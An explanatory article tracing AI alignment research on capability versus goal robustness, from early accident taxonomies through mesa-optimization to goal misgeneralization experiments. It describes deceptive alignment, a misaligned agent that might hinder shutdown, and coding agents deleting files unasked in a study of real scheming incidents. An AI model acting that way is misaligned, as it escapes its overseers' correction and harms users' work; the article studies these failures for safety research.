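# Capability Robustness and Goal Robustness in AI Alignment

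## Robustness as a type of AI accident (2016–2018)

Capability robustness and goal robustness are two properties that an AI system may keep or lose in situations unlike those in its training. Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels to a loading bay, in a warehouse where a red lamp happens to hang above the bay. In a second warehouse the floor is wet, and the robot skids and drops the parcels. It lacks capability robustness, because it is no longer competent. In a third, the red lamp hangs above a fire exit, and the robot carries every parcel there quickly and without damage. This is a lack of goal robustness, because the robot is as competent as before but pursues something its designers did not want. Until AI safety researchers explicitly distinguished the two failures in 2019, they mostly treated both as one type of accident.

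Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside a system until its outputs score well. In supervised learning, the score measures how well the outputs match labels, the correct answers that people attached to examples. In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that its designers try to make high when the agent does what they want. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Training covers only the situations that come up, in the proportions in which they occur. Statisticians call this pattern of proportions a distribution. A distributional shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use, such as the wet floor or the moved lamp.

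### Accidents sorted by their source

The undivided category of robustness comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Amodei and colleagues wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents from speculation about superintelligence to problems that could be studied by experiment. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrates each kind with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

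The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its vision so that it finds none. Better learning would not prevent this, because the harm occurs "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to evaluate it often. For example, the robot should throw out candy wrappers but keep stray phones. If it can rarely ask whether an object belongs to someone, it has to extrapolate from a few answers. Finally, the objective may be correct but the learning may go wrong, because the data were too few or badly chosen or the model was too simple. Amodei and colleagues place two problems in this last category. One is unsafe exploration, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and the other is robustness to distributional shift.

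"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats robustness failures as accidents that can happen even when the designer has chosen the right objective. In one example, a cleaning robot damages an office with harsh chemicals that it had found useful on factory floors. In another, with higher stakes, an agent overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power.

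Suppose a model is trained on data from a distribution p₀ and then used on a distribution p* that may be different. Its designers usually have plenty of labeled data from p₀ and little or none from p*. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a model to often perform well on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. An ordinary error can become dangerous if the model does not detect it. Some of these researchers had seen speech recognizers trained on clean audio get noisy audio wrong while remaining highly confident. A power grid controller with the same defect would not warn its operators when it was performing badly.

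### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Much of the statistical work on the first demand assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed. If x is an input and y is the correct answer, then p₀(x) differs from p*(x), but p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). When this assumption holds, training data can stand in for data from use if each example is weighted by p*(x)/p₀(x), a method called importance weighting.

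In a hypothetical speech recognizer's training data, 90% of the recordings are clean and 10% are noisy, but in use the proportions are reversed. The recognizer gets 2% of words wrong on clean audio and 30% wrong on noisy audio.

| | Share in training | Share in use | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 90% | 10% | 2% | 1/9 |
| Noisy audio | 10% | 90% | 30% | 9 |

On the training mix, the expected error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. In use, it is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%. The recognizer has not changed, but its high error rate on noisy recordings had little effect on the average when they made up only 10% of the mix. Applying the weights to the training recordings gives 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.2%, so the engineers can calculate the expected error in use without transcribing any recordings from use. They can also retrain with these weights, which makes an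 error on a noisy recording count 81 times as much as one on a clean recording.

Retraining helps less often than one might expect. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out that if a model can represent the true relation between x and y, weighted and unweighted training have the same ideal solution. The weights matter when the model is too simple, so that reducing errors on some inputs increases errors on others. Large neural networks can often fit their training data without this tradeoff. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) trained image classifiers on cats and dogs with weights from 1:128 to 128:1. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but by about the 230th pass through the data, all versions labeled roughly half the test images as dogs. These weights applied to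 the labels, so the experiment did not directly test covariate shift. Vo tested covariate shift separately, but every method ended near 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, so that test provides little evidence either way.

The method breaks down when p₀ and p* are far apart. If only one training recording in a thousand were noisy, its weight would be 900, nine-tenths of the total. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on which noisy recording happened to be in the set. If there were no noisy recordings, the formula would divide by zero, and no weighting could make up for the missing data. Amodei and colleagues noted that the estimate's variance becomes very large or infinite unless the two distributions are close.

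Statisticians are still working on this problem. One remedy, which Zhang and colleagues build on, raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half, for example, reduces a weight of 900 to 30. This makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift. Another difficulty is that real inputs, unlike those in the two-category example, consist of a great many numbers. The ratio must account for changes in all of them, including changes that have no bearing on the answer. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that first learns a shorter representation of the input and then computes the weights from it. The method's best guarantees require the representation to keep all the information the input contains about the answer.

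Amodei and colleagues were more troubled by the covariate shift assumption itself, which they called very strong and untestable. Unlabeled recordings from use reveal p*(x) but not p*(y|x), which can't be checked without the correct answers. Suppose the recognizer is used in a region where people pronounce "pen" the way its training speakers pronounced "pin". The sounds are familiar, so the weights are near 1, and the recognizer confidently writes the wrong word. A few labeled examples from p* would expose the problem, but the lack of such labels was the original difficulty.

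The paper also reviews responses that require less than a full model of both distributions. Engineers can train a model on several distributions at once, in the hope that one that works on all of them will work on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found this to be true in speech recognition. Engineers can also build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, or estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled data, which may be possible even when the model cannot predict accurately. When a detector flags a problem, the system can ask a human for help, though it may be unclear what to ask, and an emergency may leave no time. It can also fall back on a cautious policy from which it can always reach a safe state, or gather information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear. The authors knew of no work that combined cautious policies with methods for detecting failures on new distributions.

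### What the category left undivided

In the power grid, noisy audio and factory chemicals examples, the system misperceives its situation or holds a false belief about it. Amodei and colleagues built this into their definition of bad learning, in which the formal objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs.

The parcel robot satisfies only half of that. Its reward was correct, since in training it earned reward only for deliveries to the bay, and the reward was practical to evaluate. By elimination, its trip to the fire exit belongs under robustness to distributional shift. But perfect beliefs would not help, because the robot could know exactly where the bay is and what a fire exit is for, and still carry the parcels to the lamp. Knowing when it is performing badly would not help either if it judges its performance only by how many parcels reach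 the lamp. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might catch the case if a lamp above a different door looks unusual enough.

One example in the 2016 paper could be a failure of either capability robustness or goal robustness. A cleaning robot encounters an office pet, which it has never seen before, and tries to wash it with soap. The robot may have mistaken the animal for a dirty object, in which case better perception would fix the problem. Or it may have recognized the animal but learned to wash whatever is dirty. The behavior is the same in both cases, and the paper did not need to distinguish them.

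A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) turned many of these problems into small test environments and defined robustness more precisely. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if the two functions differ and one of robustness if they are identical. In its test of distributional shift, an agent learns a route past a lake of lava, and the test then moves the crossing by one cell. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The two standard agents tested lost their competence on the altered map, averaging −72.5 and −78.5. Some runs went straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

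Leike and colleagues argued that specification should take priority over robustness. Any agent has an incentive to become more robust, because robustness brings in more reward, whereas an agent with a faulty reward function has no incentive to repair it. This argument holds for the lava, but it assumes that the agent is still pursuing the reward. The parcel robot has a robustness problem by their definition, yet it pursues red lamps. It therefore has an incentive to get better at reaching lamps, and none to start preferring loading bays. Further training in the third warehouse could correct this, because the robot would stop receiving reward, but a system in use often receives no reward.

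In statistics, what went wrong with the lamp is called a spurious correlation, a link between two features that holds in the training data without one causing the other, and that fails elsewhere. The standard example in the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background, because nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs appear over water. The correct label for any given photograph never changes, so this failure can occur even when the covariate shift assumption holds. The survey matches causes of distributional shift to safety problems, and pairs spurious correlation with a mismatch between the objective used in training and the one the system learned. It concludes that methods for countering spurious correlation can help keep the two objectives aligned.

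That connects the fields more closely than the general warnings of 2016 did, but the match is loose. In one of the survey's examples, a driving agent trained where traffic jams occur only by day learns to associate congestion with light and handles jams at night badly. Liu and colleagues count this as a learned objective that differs from the intended one. It looks at least as much like a false belief about traffic, held by an agent whose goal is still to get its passengers through. A spurious correlation can corrupt a system's beliefs or its goals, and the statistical definition does not distinguish the two.

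### Two classifications from 2018

*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), published on 27 September 2018, announced a blog whose first post, by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns whether a system's behavior matches its operator's true intentions. Robustness concerns whether the system stays within safe limits under disturbances such as distributional shift or hostile inputs, either by preventing problems or by recovering from them. Assurance covers ways to monitor a system in operation and enforce restrictions on it, including the ability to interrupt it. Others adopted the grouping, including CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

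Assurance was the main addition to the gridworlds scheme. The parcel robot still did not clearly belong to one category. Its behavior departs from the operator's intentions, which makes it a specification problem, but only after a distributional shift, which makes it a robustness problem. One early reader wanted to count keeping the same goals under such a shift as specification, arguing that more capable systems will take on tasks further and further from their training. Another thought it could count as either.

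Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had already divided failures into benign and malign that February, in an essay on how to secure good performance in the worst case. In a benign failure, a system meets a novel situation, does not know how to handle it and performs poorly. Its behavior may be erratic, or may serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities. They can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they do not systematically work against human values. He thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He thought malign failures were less likely but more dangerous, and that it might be possible to avoid them altogether.

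His optimism came partly from an argument about training. Standard training makes a part of a model competent only by using it on training data. A model that competently pursues a wrong goal must therefore rely on parts that were already active during training, when researchers could in principle find them by looking inside the model. Ordinary incompetence may not be detectable this way, since the relevant part of the model may never have learned anything.

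Christiano's distinction is similar to the later one between capability and goal robustness, but it depends only on the system's behavior, so a failure can be malign whether the reward is faulty or correct. He acknowledged that the distinction was not always crisp. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search for the strategy that best satisfies that prediction. Even a slight error in the prediction, which is a failure of competence, would lead the system to apply all its search power to a goal the person does not share.

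## Separating capabilities from objectives (2019–2021)

Christiano's malign failures raise the question of how a system trained on a correct reward could come to pursue a wrong goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed an answer based on the trained model's internal computation. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Useful behavior alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it was the optimizer, because the cap itself does not search.

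### Objectives inside a trained model

Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its reward or loss function the base objective. If planning helps a model score well, training may produce a model that is itself an optimizer. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and call the criterion it uses to choose outputs its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

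Let θ stand for the parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. If the mesa-optimizer is perfect at pursuing its own objective, then

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training picks the parameters whose policy has the highest expected score on the base objective, while the model picks the policy that scores highest on its mesa-objective. Because the mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, two models with different mesa-objectives score the same if they act alike on the training data.

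A system's behavioral objective is what it appears to be optimizing. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from observed behavior. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, though a trivial one that gives 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to have more informative behavioral objectives.

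A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not in all later situations. For example, a cleaning robot might have learned to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. The easiest way to do this in training is to clean the floor, but after deployment the robot might vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Another robot might have the objective of minimizing the amount of matter in existence, and clean only because its world model wrongly predicts that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It would stop cleaning once its world model became more accurate. Deceptive alignment is an extreme form of pseudo-alignment in which the model behaves well in training in order to pursue its own objective later.

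Hubinger and colleagues thought pseudo-alignment would be common where many objectives fit the training data equally well, because most of them would differ from the base objective outside that data. They called their analysis speculative and wrote that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

In its review of related work, "Risks from Learned Optimization" follows "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in defining robustness as continued good performance after a distributional shift. Pseudo-alignment is one way to lack robustness, since the system may competently optimize its mesa-objective and still do badly on the base objective, so that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The paper does not name separate kinds of robustness for capabilities and objectives.

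### The red-door maze and a second axis

The paper's main example is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so a reward for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. The agent then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to the doors or to the red objects. A footnote adds that it may fail to generalize at all.

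Suppose three agents each attempt 100 of the new mazes. An attempt ends when the agent reaches a door or a red object, or runs out of time. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Doors reached | Red objects reached | Ran out of time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 89 | 0.05 |

B and C score the same on the base objective, although B finds its way through every maze and C wanders. C seems to need better navigation, while B needs a different target. B is also much more dangerous if some of the red objects are emergency switches.

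Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's lead authors, proposed separating such cases by measuring robustness on two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". He described the idea, which had not fit naturally into the paper, in a short note called *2-D Robustness* (2019). The note compares three agents. Agent A does well on both axes, B does well only on capabilities, and C does badly on capabilities. Mikulik matched C's failures to Christiano's benign failures and B's to his malign failures.

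On this view, more robustness is not always better. Suppose C had learned to seek red objects too. Better navigation might then raise its count of red objects from 6 to 95 while its average reward stayed at 0.05. Mikulik argued that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment matches them, and that designers might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations. A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down.

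Mikulik acknowledged that neither axis had an obvious measure. Ordinary robustness can be measured as the difference between a system's performance on the base objective in training and in new situations. The table seems to measure B's capabilities, but it includes red objects only because the example specifies in advance what B might be seeking. One reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested inferring a reward function from a system's behavior in the new situation, training a fresh system to do equally well on it, and counting the training steps. This would work only if the inferred reward function were the right one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) later measured the share of a model's error that comes from random variation between attempts rather than consistent bias, though consistent error can come from a false belief as well as from a goal.

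### Hubinger's definitions of 2020

Later posts named Mikulik's axes. By 30 September 2019, the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was calling them "capability robustness" and "alignment robustness". In November 2020 Evan Hubinger, another lead author of the 2019 paper, published a set of definitions that replaced "alignment robustness" with "objective robustness", which is now called goal robustness.

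| Term | Hubinger's definition, in simpler words |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective would be impact aligned |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performed optimally on the base objective, after perfect training on infinite data, would be intent aligned |
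| Objective robustness | The best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective would also be acceptable by the base objective |
| Inner alignment | The best possible policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective would be acceptable by the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution |

By referring to the best possible policy, Hubinger meant to set aside an agent's mistakes and consider only what it is aiming at. A diagram connected the terms by implications:

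- Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

The converses need not hold. For instance, an agent that does no internal search has no mesa-objective but can still have objective robustness. Hubinger also gave a version of the diagram centered on robustness, with capability robustness and objective robustness as its two parts.

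These definitions help locate a failure. If the base objective is correct and agent B is really pursuing red objects, then B has capability robustness but lacks objective robustness. However, one critic found it unclear what counts as performing "well". The critic imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a system that causes a catastrophe. By the last implication, the researcher must lack capability robustness, which seems odd if he or she is excellent at the job. The implication holds if a capable agent must foresee the harm its work will do, but this is a much stronger requirement than staying competent after a distributional shift.

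### What "inner alignment" should cover

Hubinger reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers, while others used it for any case in which a system stays competent but its goal fails to generalize. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett had objected to the focus on mesa-optimizers. He described a neural network that moves through a maze toward the nearest key because this was a good way to earn reward in training. The network doesn't need internal search to do this, since it can follow a wall until a key comes into view and then head for the key. Its goal could fail to generalize even though, by the 2019 definition, it has no mesa-objective. Barnett added that people rarely compare their options against an explicit objective either. Yet Hubinger and colleagues had used humans to illustrate mesa-optimization, because evolution selected humans for spreading their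 genes but they mostly care about other things.

Barnett gave a fuller example in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). A lunar lander trains to land on pads that are defined by a pair of flags but are always red in training. It learns simple rules for firing its thrusters based on where it sees red ground. If it later sees a blue pad and a red crater, it steers competently into the crater. One could describe the lander as mistaken about what a landing pad is, or as having a different goal. Barnett noted that it had located the red ground correctly, so learning more about the world would not necessarily fix the problem.

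Hubinger accepted that simple agents could fail this way. He thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably required optimization, but he remained uncertain. This disagreement affects which safety methods could work. Researchers might find a dangerous model's explicit objective by examining its internal workings, but if the model is a large collection of rules, it may have no such objective.

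*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated agents that kept their capabilities in a new environment but pursued the wrong objective. In an accompanying discussion in June 2021, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco contrasted Hubinger's approach with one suggested by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah suggested asking first whether a model behaves as desired on the training distribution, and then whether it behaves acceptably everywhere else, which does not require the model to have an internal objective. Koch and Langosco thought robustness failures lay on a spectrum from incompetence to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. They called their own results failures of objective robustness because many readers would have taken "inner misalignment" to mean that they had found a mesa-optimizer.

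A month later, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) proposed tying the terms more closely to the mesa-objective. Intent alignment would concern the model's internal goal, and "inner robustness" would mean pursuing that goal well after a distributional shift. One commenter supported this by arguing that when an agent appears to pursue X in a few experiments but does badly at X in a new environment, its capabilities may have failed, or it may never have had X as its goal. Measuring its performance against its true mesa-objective would avoid confusing the two. Another commenter objected that many systems, perhaps including humans, have goals made up of messy, competing heuristics, and that a useful notion of intent should cover them too.

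The dispute was partly about terminology. Everyone involved recognized that a system could stay competent while its goal failed to generalize, and "goal robustness" can describe this without settling whether the system performs internal search. But without a mesa-objective to refer to, researchers have to infer the goal from other evidence.

### Whether behavior reveals an objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already shown that an agent's behavior alone is not enough to determine what the agent wants. They were concerned with AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to other agents as well. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the agent wants and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy.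 A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To tell a capability failure from a goal failure, an observer has to know whether the fault lies in p or in R.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that outputs the policy no matter what reward function it receives. Suppose an agent always went to red doors in training and now, at a junction between a blue door and a red object, goes to the red object. Many different pairs of planner and reward function fit this behavior.

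| What B wants | How B plans |
|---|---|
| To reach red things | Chooses the best action |
| To avoid red things | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to red things whatever the reward |
| To reach doors | Chooses the best action if doors are red and the worst if they are blue |

B's behavior is a failure of goal robustness if it wants red things and plans well, but a failure of capability robustness if it wants doors and its planning reverses when they turn blue. Watching B in more mazes would not show which it is, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state. A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* cited a more encouraging result, that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. But that result assumes that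 the agent always acts optimally, and the observer is partly trying to find out whether the agent is competent.

Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out the stranger pairs of planner and reward function that fit an agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the pair in which the agent wants nothing needs almost no more than that. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so an agent's true reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer than one in which the person wants nothing and just acts as observed, because it would have to specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue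 for this last point but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language.

Koch and Langosco pointed out that the problem directly affects Hubinger's definition of capability robustness. If inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent acts optimally, the recovered objective may be to do whatever the agent does. C would then be a perfect agent whose objective is to wander, and no system could lack capability robustness. If the method instead corrects for mistakes, someone must decide which behaviors are mistakes and which reflect unusual preferences. Judging capabilities by the base objective doesn't help either, since any incompetent agent would then also appear to have the wrong objective.

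A reader of *2-D Robustness* asked why two axes were better than one if nobody could separate a policy into a planner and a reward function. Another replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had ruled this out only when working from behavior without additional assumptions, and that people often have more information. For example, engineers who write a robot's reward function and search algorithm themselves may be able to see that it failed on new terrain because the search was too hard. With trained models, researchers can often learn more through fine-tuning, a short period of further training, or by changing the prompt, the instructions given to a language model. C probably could navigate already if a few mazes with blue doors were enough to turn it into a reliable door-finder, and probably lacked the skill if it needed as much training as a new agent. Similarly, a language model that succeeds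 when the prompt is reworded must already have had the ability.

This reply is convincing for many practical cases and is compatible with the theorem. Researchers would dismiss the idea that B's planning reverses when doors turn blue, because they know of nothing in its training that would produce such a planner. That judgment relies on knowledge of how training works, which they could not have gained from B's behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves saw "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann took this as evidence of shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational.

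The evidence is weaker when investigators can't experiment on the system. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched public information for real incidents of AI scheming, discusses coding agents that delete files without being asked. Such an agent may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The researchers told their automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when it was uncertain, but they still considered the boundary between these explanations "inherently blurred". They expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation for some of these incidents as models improve.

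## Experiments and definitions of goal misgeneralization (2021–2022)

Simple video games make it easier to tell a wrong goal from a mistake, because researchers can train the agent themselves, change one feature of the game and watch what happens. In 2021, Koch and colleagues used such games for the first explicit demonstrations of "objective robustness failures", in which an agent competently pursues the wrong objective. The 2022 version of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has Langosco as first author and uses the term "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed.

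### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must run and jump past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorizing routes, with the coin always at the far right. They then tested it with the coin at random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the right end. For comparison, slides from the 2022 conference include a capability failure in the same game, which the team caused by changing the contrast of the images the agent received.

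The team also trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels. They counted a goal failure when an agent missed the coin and reached the end, and a capability failure when it died or got stuck. In the 2021 results, moving the coin in 2% of levels cut goal failures to about a third. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), Koch and Langosco's post about the experiments, noticed that capability failures became more frequent at the same time. The commenter guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but were not yet skilled enough to do anything more complicated.

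The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

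The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that sought what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back. A reward for touching coins had produced a critic that valued the wall and an actor that moved right. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of its behavior.

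### Colors and keys

In CoinRun, the agent could have learned either to seek the intended object or to travel in one direction. To test two visual cues against each other, the team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in color but not in shape, in 89% of 102 tests. This is a failure only if the designers wanted lines, since the agent could not have learned from training whether color or shape mattered.

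Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reexamined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that shrinking the game's images to the agent's input size made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect lines the agent could not see. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

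When the line was green, however, many agents chose the line while others chose the gem. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue grids, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that had learned to find its target in the red grid would detect a yellow gem but not a green line. The apparent preference for color over shape therefore came at least partly from which color grid the agent happened to rely on, and retraining with a different random seed could reverse it.

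In Koch and colleagues' third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. The test reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen.

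### Agents and devices

Researchers at first judged these agents competent by eye. The 2022 version of the paper replaced this judgment with a comparison of two explanations for an agent's path, using a method developed by Laurent Orseau and others. In the first, the system is an "agent" that has a goal and usually takes the best action toward it. In the second, it is a "device" that follows a fixed table of actions for each observation.

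If τ is the path, R a possible goal and d a possible device, then

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ | R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ | d).

The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device was before anyone saw the path. Under this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under p_agt than under p_dev.

The team tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. They treated every accessible square as an equally plausible goal and let devices detect only the type of square in front of them. Both explanations allowed for random errors. The table gives negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

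| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal moves (goal failure) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the starting point moves (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the goal failure, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. If the logarithms are natural, the path is about eight million times more probable for an agent than for a device. For the capability failure, the device explanation is favored by about 14 to 1. The method classifies both the goal failure and the fully robust policy as agents, and only the goal failure's low reward distinguishes them.

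The researchers deliberately chose clear cases, generating the paths from simple rules instead of training agents, so the table shows that the formula works when the right answer is obvious. They acknowledged that in larger environments, sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Choosing the weights also requires the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be unavoidable. In CoinRun, "move right and jump over obstacles" is close to a fixed rule, so the result could depend on how elaborate a device the researchers allow.

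### The anti-expert and "What's 6?"

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from other kinds of system. In one, an agent in a three-dimensional landscape must visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at first, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it.

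The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, scoring far lower than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Training had never rewarded it for following another agent, although a separate part of the training had it predict the bot's relative position, which may have encouraged it to follow.

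When the researchers instead flipped the same agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1 in this game, so the agent earned less when it failed competently than when it got stuck.

Another example used prompting rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question, despite an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

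In a third case, the agent caused the distributional shift itself. It earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, unless it was carrying a shield. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so it learned to prioritize shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. Training on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, fixed the problem.

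### A second definition

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover language models as well as reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning (such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data) to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. A model's behavior is consistent with the goal of performing a task if the model already does the task well without tuning.

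Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

- The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Koch and colleagues' definition has no equivalent of the first requirement. Shah and colleagues added it because they would call a failure a capability failure if the model could not pursue the intended goal at all. They described their account of capability as provisional, and it does not specify how much tuning counts as "a little".

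The two definitions can disagree about CoinRun. Suppose two hypothetical agents, D and E, both run to the end of the level and ignore a moved coin, and a new agent needs 200 million training steps to learn to collect coins wherever they are.

| Agent | Further training needed to collect moved coins | Koch and colleagues' definition | Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 million steps | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
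| E | 180 million steps | Goal misgeneralization | Capability misgeneralization |

Both agents earn little reward and can easily be described as heading for the right-hand end, so both meet the first definition. Under the second, E lacks the ability to collect moved coins, no matter how well it runs and jumps.

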